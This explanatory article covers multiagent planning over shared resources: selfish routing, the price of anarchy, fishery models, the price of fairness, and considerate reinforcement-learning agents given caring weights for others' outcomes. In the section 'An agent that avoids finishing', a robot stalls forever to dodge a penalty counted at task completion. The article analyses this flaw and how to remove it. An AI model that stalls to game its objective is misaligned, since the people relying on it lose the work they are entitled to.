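# Cooperative and Self-Interested Planning Among Agents That Share a Resource

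## Shared resources, plans and other agents' needs

People, companies, robots and computer programs often depend on the same road, machine, battery or fish stock, and what one of them uses changes what is left for the rest. Multiagent planning, a field that combines artificial intelligence, economics and game theory, studies how such parties choose their actions ahead of time. Each can plan only for itself, or plan so that the others still get what they need. Fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation water dealt with this problem long before software existed. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021), a survey of planning under shared limits, gives the example of electric cars charging on one street, which can together exceed what the local grid can carry.

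### Agents, plans and values

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a commuter, a trawler captain, a warehouse robot or a program that edits code. Some agents react only to what they sense at the moment. Others plan, which means they take account of situations they expect later. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (de Weerdt and Clement, 2009) illustrates the difference by comparing a traveller who has a compass with one who has a map and so does not end up at a river without a bridge.

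A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the world from its present state to one in which the agent's goal holds. Plans that work separately can fail together. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, gives the example of a couple with one car. Each spouse plans to take the car to work, but they cannot carry out both plans. If the husband drops his wife at her workplace and then drives to his own, both arrive, but he has to make a detour. Planners call the wife's need for a ride a constraint, a condition that must be met for her plan to work.

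A fixed sequence of actions works well when the world is predictable. When outcomes are uncertain, planners instead use a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in ("if the bridge is jammed, go round by the ford").

To compare policies one needs numbers. A reward scores a single step, for instance minus one for each minute in traffic. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy, which is why a full tank is worth something before the trip has begun. Most models count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, slightly simplified, the value of a state s under a policy π is

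V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward of the next step and E is the average over the ways things may go. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the next step, as 9 one step later and as 8.1 the step after that. Somebody who eats the whole cake tonight has a low γ.

### Three kinds of shared resource

How one user harms another depends on what happens to the resource after use.

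A reusable resource, such as a road, a printer or a hammer, has a limited capacity at each moment but is fully available again once its users have finished. Agents that share one therefore harm each other by causing delay. Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so that others who need the tool have to wait. Delay can also build gradually, well before the resource is full. In *Multiagent Resource Allocation with Sharable Items*, Airiau and Endriss model an agent's benefit as what the resources would be worth to it in isolation minus a congestion cost that depends on how many others share each one. Capacity is also sometimes smaller than it looks. In *Formalizing Resources for Planning*, Bedrax-Weiss, McGann and Ramakrishnan point out that when six diners sit at a restaurant table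 for ten, nobody else can use the other four seats.

Unlike a road, fuel is used up, as is a fixed sum of money or the charge in a battery that nobody can recharge before the job ends. The harm is shortage, which tends to fall on whoever comes last. According to de Nijs and colleagues, the agents' combined use of a road must stay within the limit at every time step, while their combined use of a fuel store must stay within the limit over all time steps together. A limit of ten therefore allows ten cars on the road every minute, but only ten litres of fuel in total.

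Fish, forests and pastures regrow from what their users leave behind, unlike a tank that a lorry can refill by the same amount however empty it is. Catching fish also removes their future offspring, so it lowers the future supply. Past some point the loss may not reverse, as when overuse makes a fish population collapse or stops a forest from replacing the trees that people cut (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002, *The Drama of the Commons*). The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now classes 62.4% of fish stocks as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5% in its report two years earlier, according to the fishery certifier MSC (2026). The newer report uses a new method and covers more stocks, so these changes may explain part of the drop.

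Authors label resources differently, which can mislead readers. De Nijs and colleagues call roads and tools "replenishable", but Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues use the word mainly for things like a refillable tank or a rechargeable battery. Neither usage is specific to the fishery.

### Why sensible users can ruin a resource

In all of these cases, the agent that causes the harm may not feel it. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that results from an agent's action and that the agent's own objective leaves out. For example, someone who vacuums their carpet at midnight may disturb the people downstairs. Externalities can also be beneficial. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example of a couple, the wife takes the car to a baseball game, which empties the garage where her husband was hoping to do some carpentry.

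Social welfare is the sum of all agents' outcomes. If one flatmate gains 3 from a loud party and another loses 5, social welfare falls by 2. The sum does not show who gained and who lost.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans from which no agent gains by changing its own plan alone. For example, when everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left alone only risks a collision. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, however. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all of them are worse off if none cooperates than if all do.

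Suppose four boats fish the same bay. Each tonne of fish left in the water becomes two tonnes by next season, which the boats then split equally. A captain who leaves a tonne gets only half a tonne back, so taking it now is better for that captain whatever the others do. Everyone taking now is therefore the Nash equilibrium, and each boat lands one tonne, even though each would land two next season if they all waited (worth 1.8 tonnes now at a discount factor of 0.9).

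Fisheries are prone to this because they are common-pool resources. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, defines these as resources that are hard to keep users out of and in which whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. The review also warns against treating the dilemma as inevitable, since groups of users have often made their own rules and sustained a resource over long periods.

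### Self-interested, considerate, cooperative

A self-interested agent chooses its plan only by how the plan affects its own objective. It may still behave well towards others. For example, it may return a shared hammer promptly because it would otherwise lose its key to the shed, and an onlooker could not tell this from kindness.

A considerate agent pursues its own task while giving some weight to how its plan affects others. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen that cooks its dish but does not finish the milk if others might need some later.

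A fully cooperative agent picks the plan that is best for the joint objective, usually social welfare, and has no separate objective of its own. For example, it would leave its own dish uncooked if the group gained more that way.

Caring weights can express all of this. They are the numbers by which an agent multiplies others' outcomes when it adds them to its own objective. A small grid world from the same 2024 paper shows that more care does not always produce more cooperation. An AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit. Each step lowers the walker's outcome by 1, and Alice's outcome falls by 20 if someone walks on her flowers. The AI agent always weights Bob and itself equally. When it gives Alice no weight, it cuts through her garden. At a weight of 1, it takes the longer way round. At a weight of 10, it builds a fence, which lowers its own outcome by 50 and makes Bob take the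 long way too. With every weight at 1, the agent maximised the sum of the three outcomes and built no fence, so the fence must lower that sum.

An agent's ability to predict others is separate from which of the three attitudes it takes towards them. A self-interested agent can have a detailed and accurate model of other agents. For example, a shopper who knows that the neighbours come for the last loaves at nine can use that knowledge to arrive at ten to nine and buy the bread first. In the 2021 paper's terms, the planner can include other agents' behaviour in its model of how the world changes, much as it would include the weather, while giving their rewards zero weight in its objective. Better prediction then makes it a better competitor. An agent can also care about others but predict their needs badly, as when a well-meaning chef saves the milk for a student who is allergic to it.

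### Three agents, two places

In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, three agents share a resource, such as a bridge or a communication line, that two agents can use at a time. Agents 1 and 3 each need it for two time units, and agent 2 needs it for three. Using the resource has no cost, while waiting for it has a cost of 1 per time unit. Without the other agents, each agent would finish at no cost because it would never have to wait.

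Together the three agents must wait at least two time units. All three need the resource in the first unit, but it has only two places, so at least one must wait. Each agent needs the resource for at least two units, so all three still need it in the second unit, and at least one must wait again. No one has to wait after that, as these schedules show. The first two schedules are Zlotkin and Rosenschein's, and the others follow from the same rules.

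| Who waits | Agent 1 finishes after | Agent 2 finishes after | Agent 3 finishes after | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3, two units | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 2, two units | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 1, two units | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents 2 and 3, one unit each | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

To share the burden as in the last row, one agent must stop and resume later, which the rules allow because only accumulated use counts. Sharing can increase the total waiting time. If agents 1 and 3 each wait one unit, all three agents still need one more unit of use when the third time unit begins, and the total rises to 3.

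The four schedules have the same total waiting cost, so even a fully cooperative planner who knew only these costs would have no reason to prefer one over another. Each agent prefers any schedule in which another agent waits. The resource is free again after four time units when agent 3 waits and after five when agent 2 waits, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that agents concerned only with their own waiting do not care about this difference.

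If agent 3 must finish within three time units, the schedule in which it waits twice is no longer acceptable, but the other three still are. If agent 2 has the same deadline, it cannot wait at all, because it needs all three units. That leaves one place for agents 1 and 3 during those units, and agent 3 must have it for two of them. Agent 1 can use the resource for at most one of the three units, so it has to wait for two. No other arrangement meets both deadlines, although neither applies to agent 1.

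If agent 1 insisted on its place from the start, agents 2 and 3 would wait a total of two units, and one of them would also miss its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as a loss of 8, agent 1 loses 2 by standing aside and spares the others a loss of 10, so any caring weight above 0.2 would be enough to make it wait. A self-interested agent 1 would keep its place even if it knew both deadlines, unless bargaining or a payment gave it a reason of its own to move.

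Every method for sharing a resource therefore needs a way for an agent to learn what the others need. They may tell it, it may infer their needs from their behaviour, or it may have to allow for many possible goals at once. The method also needs a reason for the agent to act on what it has learned when doing so leaves it worse off and benefits someone else.

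## What self-interest costs the group and what restraint costs the agent

When agent 1 stood aside at the shared bridge, it lost 2 and spared the other two agents a loss of 10. In larger problems, we can also ask how much worse off a group is when nobody holds back, and how much an agent gives up when it does. Economists and computer scientists have studied both questions in simple models of roads, fisheries and divided resources, where they can calculate the self-interested outcome and compare it with the best possible one.

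### Two roads

The usual measure of the group's loss is the price of anarchy, which is the group's total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any set of plans could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest does no harm, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the total cost. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit the ratio to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou and the name to Papadimitriou.

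The standard example, which *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, has a large number of drivers and two roads across a city. The ring road always takes an hour. The town road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them use it and an hour if they all do. Since the town road is never slower than the ring road, every self-interested driver takes it, and everyone travels for an hour.

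If only a share x took the town road, the average trip would last

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it comes to 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The even split would leave no driver worse off. Half the drivers would still travel for an hour, and the other half would travel for 30 minutes. Self-interested drivers do not reach this split because a driver who moves to the ring road saves no time and only makes the trip slightly faster for those who stay on the town road. The split also would not last, because anyone on the ring road could halve their trip by switching back.

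One more driver on the town road spends x hours on the trip and slows the share x of drivers already there, which adds another x hours, for a total of 2x across the group. Roughgarden and Tardos call the added delay to others, which is the externality from the previous section, the "conscientious" term. Drivers who counted this delay in full, or paid an equivalent toll, would stop joining the town road once 2x reached 1, which is the even split.

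Self-interest can even make a new road slow everyone down, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose there are two routes across a city. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, and everyone needs an hour and a half. Then the city opens a shortcut that takes no time and joins the two stretches that can get crowded. All drivers now take one crowded stretch, the shortcut and the other crowded stretch, which takes two hours. A driver who went back to an old route alone would still need two hours, so nobody does. If the city closed the shortcut, everyone would save half an hour.

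### How large the loss can get

The ratio is 4/3 in both examples, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it cannot be higher when travel times are linear. This means that a road carrying traffic x takes a·x + b hours to travel, where a and b are not negative. The bound holds for a network of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations.

The proof compares the equilibrium with the same pattern of traffic at half the volume. On a linear road, where a trip takes a·x + b at traffic x, one more driver adds 2a·x + b to the group's total travel time. At half the traffic, one more driver adds a·x + b, which is the time a trip takes at full traffic. The equilibrium pattern at half volume is therefore the best way to route half the drivers, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. However the other half are routed, each adds at least as much to the group's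 total as an equilibrium trip takes, so together they add at least half of the equilibrium total. The best routing of all the drivers therefore takes at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium total, and on Pigou's roads it takes exactly 3/4.

The result assumes an idealised setting in which each driver makes up a negligible share of the traffic, knows the travel times precisely and has settled into a routine, as daily commuters might. It also assumes that the amount of traffic is fixed, so congestion doesn't lead anyone to stay at home.

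The assumption that travel time rises linearly with traffic matters most. Suppose the town road takes x¹⁰ hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, so that it is very fast until nearly everyone is on it. Self-interested drivers still all use it and need an hour. In the best arrangement, about 79% of them use it and arrive in five and a half minutes, while the rest spend an hour on the ring road. The average trip then lasts about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Roughgarden and Tardos found a guarantee that holds however steeply travel times rise: total travel time at equilibrium is never more than it would be under the best routing of twice as much traffic.

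The number of users matters too. Suppose two lorry firms each make up half of the traffic on Pigou's roads and neither can split its fleet. If both use the town road, each needs an hour. If they use different roads, the average is 3/4 of an hour. Neither firm gains by switching roads in either case, so both are equilibria. The second is also the best possible outcome, which is why the definition has to specify the worst equilibrium. With many tiny users, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so it doesn't matter which one the definition uses.

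A few large users can also do more damage than many small ones. When users have equal loads that they cannot split, the worst ratio for linear costs is 2.5 rather than 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos also constructed a network with two such users, where delays rise steeply near capacity, and showed that the equilibrium can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best outcome. A few programs sharing a server may be more like these users than like the commuters.

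These are worst cases, and real traffic may do better. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. The estimated quantity is at least as large as the price of anarchy, so the city's price of anarchy is probably lower. But the paper also describes a network where self-interested routing remains inefficient in both light and heavy traffic.

### Fishing a stock that regrows

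A fleet's catch this season changes the stock that every later season starts with, whereas a traffic jam is gone by the next morning. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models this with two countries that fish the same stock. Each country takes the other's catch into account but reacts only to the current number of fish, not to what the other did before. In Da Costa's description of the model, the countries may not make threats, and they eat their catch rather than sell it.

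Let an unfished sea hold a stock of 1. If the countries leave an amount R in the water, the next season starts with R^α, where α is a growth exponent between 0 and 1. A catch of c is worth its natural logarithm, ln c, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each season counts only γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. α and γ matter mainly through their product, k = α·γ.

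The shares the countries leave follow from a short calculation. If a country starts a season with 1% more fish, it can catch 1% more now, α% more next season, and so on. Its total gain is proportional to 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k). Leaving 1% more in the water therefore brings each country a future gain proportional to k/(1 − k), which is 9 when k = 0.9.

A self-interested country weighs its present catch only against its own future, so it stops fishing when the amount left in the water is 9 times its own catch. Two such countries each catch 1/11 of the stock and leave 9/11, or about 82%. A joint planner counts the benefit of the remaining fish to both countries, so it leaves 18 times what each country catches. Each country then catches 1/20 of the stock, and 90% remains. In general, if the planner leaves a share k of the stock, the two self-interested countries leave k/(2 − k).

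The gap widens with more users. With four countries, the planner still leaves 90%, but self-interested countries leave 9/13, or 69%. With ten, self-interested countries leave 47%. *Fish Wars* extends the model in this way to any number of countries and studies what happens when some form coalitions.

The difference between 90% and 82% compounds over the seasons. The table uses α = 10/11 and γ = 0.99, which give k = 0.9. The middle row adds the case where one country keeps to its share of the joint plan while the other does whatever is best for itself. The last column shows how well off each country is over all seasons, starting from the same stock. An outcome of 77 means the country is as well off as it would be under the joint plan with every catch reduced to 77% of its size.

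| Who holds back | Share of stock each takes | Share left | Long-run stock (unfished = 100) | Outcome for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% and 5% | 90% | 35 | 100 and 100 |
| One | 5% and 9.5% | 85.5% | 21 | 63 and 120 |
| Neither | 9.1% and 9.1% | 82% | 13 | 77 and 77 |

When neither country holds back, they take nearly twice as large a share of the stock but catch about 30% less fish in the long run, because so few are left. Both would prefer the joint plan. However, a country that holds back alone ends up at 63 rather than 77, a loss of 14 points, and most of what it leaves benefits its rival. If the rival does hold back, a country can still raise its own outcome from 100 to 120 by fishing harder. This is a social dilemma. Bischi, Lamantia and Sbragia describe the same pattern among fishing firms, where one firm that harvests intensively while the others preserve the stock may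 make very high profits and cause the others severe losses.

Even the self-interested countries do not wipe out the fish. One reason is that they value a catch by its logarithm, so a season with no catch would be infinitely bad for them. The four boats in the earlier bay counted plain tonnes and took everything. Another reason is that the stock multiplies faster the smaller it gets. With α = 10/11, a stock at 1% of the unfished level grows by about half in a season, and one at a millionth of that level more than triples. As long as the countries leave a fixed share of the fish each season, the stock settles above zero.

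Real fish populations can collapse, and if the same shares caused a collapse, the harm would be much larger than the table suggests. The model therefore shows that over-use can do harm without a collapse, but it cannot show that a given fishery is safe.

Fish also move, which makes it harder for an agent to know what its restraint is worth. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) works out how the planner and self-interested users behave when the stock migrates across a network of places, some of them reserves. The value of leaving a fish in one place then depends partly on where it migrates.

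### When the best total is bad for someone

In the fishery, the joint plan treats both countries alike, and on Pigou's roads nobody is worse off at the best split. A small change to the roads makes some drivers worse off at the best split than in equilibrium. Roughgarden, in *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, makes the ring road almost twice as slow as the town road at its most crowded. If the ring road takes 108 minutes and the town road still takes 60 when everyone uses it, all drivers use the town road in equilibrium.

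Total travel time is lowest when 10 out of every 100 drivers take the ring road. The other 90 then need 54 minutes each and save 540 minutes between them, while the ten lose 480. The group saves 60 minutes out of 6,000, or 1%, but the ten have to travel 80% longer, so it would be understandable if they refused.

Roughgarden defines a network's unfairness as the largest ratio of a driver's travel time in the best arrangement to that driver's travel time in equilibrium. If travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, unfairness is at most 2, and versions of this example come arbitrarily close to 2. Unfairness can be much higher if travel time rises more steeply. Roughgarden also notes that some planners respond by minimising total travel time under the condition that nobody's route becomes much longer than in equilibrium.

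A plan that is efficient for the group may be unacceptable to some agents. To judge this, we compare each agent's outcome under the plan with what that agent would get without it.

Such objections can block large gains. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis discuss proposals for managing air traffic that could dramatically cut airlines' delay costs. Most have not been implemented, ostensibly because of fairness, since some airlines would clearly gain while others might end up worse off than they are now.

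### The price of fairness

One could instead insist on a fair division and accept a lower total. Bertsimas and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fair rule) / best total

The price of fairness is the share of the group's maximum possible benefit that is lost by being fair, whereas the price of anarchy is a ratio of costs. A value of 0 means that fairness doesn't reduce the group's benefit, and a value near 1 means that almost all of it is lost.

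Suppose two students and a drummer share a room for 12 hours a day. The students can work there together, but the drummer needs the room alone. All three value each hour of use equally. Total use is highest, at 24 hours (12 for each student), when the students have the room all day and the drummer gets no time in it.

The price of fairness here depends on the rule. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. It gives the students 6 hours together and the drummer 6 hours alone, so the total falls to 18 hours and the price of fairness is 25%. Proportional fairness is a milder rule. It chooses the division where any change would cause percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. Here it gives the students 8 hours and the drummer 4. Moving one more hour to the drummer would be a 25% gain for the drummer and a 12.5% loss for each student, so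 the gain would equal the students' combined losses. The total is 20 hours and the price is about 17%.

The students have no self-interested reason to accept either rule if they could otherwise occupy the room all day. A fair division can still leave some agents worse off than they would be without it, so fairness alone does not make a plan acceptable to everyone.

The room is in fact the worst case for three agents. For n agents who would each get the same benefit from having the resource entirely to themselves, and who can divide it or take turns, Bertsimas and colleagues' bound on the price of max-min fairness is

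1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

This gives about 11% for two agents, 25% for three and 64% for nine. The last figure matches an example in which five students can share a room but four drummers each need it alone. Total use is highest when the five students have the room all day, which makes five person-days. Max-min fairness gives everyone a fifth of the day, which makes only 1.8 person-days, or 64% less.

Fairness can reduce the group's total far more when agents differ in how much they can get out of the resource. If a machine earns one workshop 100 a day and another workshop 1 a day, max-min fairness gives the less productive workshop the machine about 99% of the time, so that both earn 0.99. The total falls from 100 to about 2, a loss of 98% with only two agents. Cao and Ding (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, derived exact limits for such unequal cases under both max-min and proportional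 fairness. The loss also depends on the unit used to compare shares. If the workshops compared hours of use instead of earnings, each would get the machine for half the day, and the total would fall only to 50.5.

A high price of fairness comes from conflicts like the one between the drummers and the students, where helping one agent shuts out several others. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), which studies items that agents cannot split, points out that the worst-case loss from fairness may approach 100% as the number of agents grows, but may be small when the agents' utilities are similar.

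## Giving other agents' outcomes a weight in the objective

Drivers on Pigou's roads would settle on the best split if they counted the delay they cause to others. The most direct way to build an agent that does this is to give it caring weights. With one other agent and a weight a, the agent maximises

own outcome + a × the other agent's outcome

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the agent's own outcome by c and raises another agent's outcome by b. If the agent gives the other's outcome a weight of a, the sacrifice raises the weighted sum of outcomes when a·b is greater than c, so the agent makes it whenever a is above c/b. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) points out that biologists use the same inequality, known as Hamilton's rule, to predict when an animal will help another. In biology, the weight is how closely the two animals are related.

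At a weight of 1 or less, an agent makes a sacrifice only if the other agent gains more than the first one loses, so each sacrifice raises the total. Above 1, a sacrifice can lower the total. For example, an agent with a weight of 2 would give up 15 minutes to save another agent 10.

### Adding others' prospects to the reward

Alamdari and colleagues worked out the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Their main formula is for agents that take turns. The considerate agent, which they call the acting agent, completes its task, and others then use whatever it has left behind. Until its last step, the acting agent receives only its own reward r₁. On the last step, which leaves the world in a state s′, it receives

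r₁ + γ·α·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function for whoever comes next, so V(s′) is how well they can expect to do from s′. P(V) is the probability that this value function is the right one, and Σ adds up all the possibilities. α is the caring weight and γ is the discount factor. (The full formula also has a weight on r₁, which is 1 in the experiments below.)

For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the next user of a shed needs the hammer and would do 50 points worse without it. If we ignore the discount, an agent that keeps the hammer lowers the next user's expected outcome by 35 points. With a caring weight of 0.1, this lowers the agent's own objective by 3.5, so it will return the hammer if the detour would lower its objective by less.

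The agent doesn't need to know how many others will come or what they will do, because the value functions already include this. Somebody still has to supply those functions. Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources but do not try to solve the problem of obtaining them.

When agents act at the same time, the acting agent receives a share of the others' rewards at every step:

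r₁ + Σ αᵢ × (expected reward of agent i on this step)

The objective gives each other agent i its own weight αᵢ, so the acting agent needs estimates of the others' reward functions. It also treats their policies as fixed, which keeps the calculation manageable but means the model cannot show whether others would learn to take advantage of a considerate agent.

### One key for two agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested the simultaneous version in a small grid world where two agents each have to make a box and leave. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and loses 1 point per step. The other agent follows fixed rules. It takes the key if it can. If the key is missing, it collects its materials and waits at a storage place near the exit. Once it has made its box, it leaves the key there. If it never gets the key, it loses 100 points for failing its task.

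The acting agent learned one of three plans, depending on its caring weight.

| Acting agent's plan | Caring weight | Acting agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Uses the key, then returns it | between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the acting agent worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 90, so any weight above 1/90 (about 0.011) is enough. Letting the other agent go first leaves the acting agent worse off by another 8 and the other agent better off by 8, so it requires a weight above 1. It doesn't improve the total because it only changes who waits.

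Any weight between 0.02 and 0.99 leads to the same behaviour, so a designer could guess badly and still get a considerate agent. However, the range is this wide only because the experimenters set the penalty for failure at 100. If the penalty were 20, returning the key would improve the other agent's outcome by only 10, and the acting agent would need a weight above 0.1 to return it.

A caring weight therefore means little until we know the units of both agents' rewards. Multiplying all of the other agent's rewards by 100 would have the same effect as multiplying the weight by 100. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest using the weights to put rewards on a common scale, but say the right values may be hard to find. Minutes or money provide a shared unit, though a minute may matter more to an ambulance crew than to a shopper. Agents that report their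 own needs would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

### Too much care

In another version of the experiment, the other agent arrives only after the acting agent has left. Besides returning the key, the acting agent can now carry a spare hammer and spare wood to the factory for the next agent, at an extra cost of 12 for the wood, and leave the key near the door where the next agent will enter.

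The caring weight ranged from 0 to 7. At 0, the agent left with the key. At low positive weights, it dropped the key off on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the next agent a great deal. At high weights, it also carried the materials, although the next agent could have fetched them while giving up no more reward. This lowered the two agents' average reward, much as the fence around Alice's flowers lowered the total in the garden example.

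If all rewards are in a common unit, this suggests 1 as a sensible upper limit. Who should choose the weight is still an open question. The owner of a delivery robot would prefer a low weight, while the people it passes on the pavement would prefer a high one. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could also choose a negative weight, which would make the agent seek to harm others.

A reasonable weight does not help much if the agent is wrong about what others need. In a 2022 version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues compared two considerate agents in a simulated kitchen, both with a weight of 1. One used the next cook's value function, while the other imagined itself as the next cook, an approach they adapted from earlier work on protecting an agent's own future tasks.

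When the next cook had a peanut allergy, the agent that imagined itself as the next cook took one step to clean up, but the next cook still could not use the kitchen. The agent that used the next cook's value function took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost no time. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next cook put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter next cook needed an extra step.

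### Whose outcome to protect

The formula for taking turns adds the average of the possible outcomes for others. The paper also gives alternatives to this average.

| Rule | What the agent adds, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V)·V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above 0 |
| No credit for improvement | Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state |

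The choice of rule affects where an agent leaves a shared toy. In one experiment, six agents enter a grid world separately, each from its own entry point, to play with a doll. The acting agent has a caring weight of 10 and decides where to leave the doll for the others. Under the average rule, it leaves the doll close to most of them. Under the worst-case rule, it minimizes the distance to the furthest agent. Under the no-credit rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the six.

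Each rule has a drawback. The average rule can sacrifice a minority. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up could determine where the doll goes. The no-credit rule discourages harm but gives no reason to help. It also allows the agent to harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it.

Alamdari and colleagues also propose protecting the worst-off agent, similar to the max-min fairness described earlier. For each agent, the acting agent averages the outcome over its uncertainty about that agent and multiplies the average by the agent's weight. It then adds only the lowest result to its objective. Because it applies the weights before comparing the results, they can have the opposite of their intended effect. A higher weight gives an agent more protection when outcomes are negative, because it lowers that agent's result,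 but may give it less when outcomes are positive, because it raises the result.

### An agent that avoids finishing

In the turn-taking formula, others' outcomes only count once the acting agent finishes, which can give that agent a reason never to finish. Suppose a robot earns 5 for completing its task, loses nothing by standing idle and has a caring weight of 1. The next user will lose 1 on each of the 33 steps its job takes, however tidy the robot leaves the workshop. Without discounting, the robot's objective is 5 − 33 = −28 if it finishes and 0 if it stands idle forever, so it stands idle.

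Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step costs the agent something, and the agent has some policy that is certain to finish. Idling forever then has an infinite cost, which no finite charge at the end can exceed. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, idling forever at a cost of 1 per step costs only 10 in total, which a large enough final charge could exceed.

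The robot in this example stalls to avoid a penalty for something it did not cause, since the next user's job takes 33 steps anyway. Penalizing it only for making the next user worse off would remove its reason to stall, as long as it can finish without doing harm. The simultaneous version also reduces the problem, because it counts others' losses as they happen, whether or not the agent has finished.

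### Caring drivers

So far, one agent has cared and the others have followed fixed policies. If everyone on Pigou's roads gives the others a caring weight of a, a driver on the town road counts x hours for their own trip and a·x for the delay they cause. The total, (1 + a)·x, equals the hour on the ring road when

x = 1/(1 + a)

| Caring weight | Share on the town road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
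| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 minutes |

A small weight on other drivers' outcomes achieves most of the possible saving. A weight of 0.25 achieves 64% of it, and a weight of 0.5 achieves 89%. With a weight of 2, too many drivers avoid the town road, and the average trip is as long as with a weight of 0.5.

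Care helps even more when delays rise steeply. If the town road takes x¹⁰ hours, a weight of only 0.1 cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 32. The best arrangement averages 17 minutes. Chen and colleagues prove that when traffic consists of very many tiny users, each with a caring weight of at least a, the price of anarchy is at most 1/a for a wide range of delay curves, including this one. For linear delays, it is at most 4/(3 + 2a − a²), which falls from 4/3 without care to 1 with full care.

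These limits assume that everyone gives some weight to others' outcomes. When altruistic and selfish drivers share a network, the altruists can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) studies when altruists are certain to help in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side. Such networks exclude the shortcut in Braess's paradox.

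### When caring makes the worst case worse

With a few large users, more care can raise the price of anarchy. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism*, studied users with equal loads that they cannot split and delays that rise linearly. If everyone has a caring weight of a between 0 and 1, the worst possible ratio is

(5 + 4a)/(2 + a)

This rises from the 2.5 already given for selfish users to 3 for users who care about others as much as themselves.

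*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example that reaches this limit. With a weight of 1, we can picture it as three programs sharing three slow servers and three fast ones. A slow server takes 2 minutes times the number of programs using it, and a fast server takes 1 minute times that number. Each program can choose a short plan of one slow and one fast server, or a long plan of two slow servers and one fast one. If all three choose their short plans, no two programs share a server, and each finishes in 3 minutes. If all choose their long plans, every slow server has two users, and each program needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

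A selfish program would always choose its short plan, which is faster for it whatever the others do. Three fully caring programs, however, can get stuck on their long plans. If one switches, it finishes in 8 minutes instead of 9, but it crowds servers that the others need. One of the others takes a minute longer, and the third's time doesn't change. The total stays at 27 minutes, so the caring program has no reason to switch, even though a total of 9 minutes is possible.

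Chen and colleagues explain that a change of plan may affect many other users. A caring agent gives more weight to those effects, so it stays in arrangements that a selfish agent would abandon. In their example, the three programs would save 18 minutes if they switched together, but none does at the weight used. With a slightly lower weight, each program would switch, although Chen and colleagues can adjust the delays to create the same trap for any weight up to 1.

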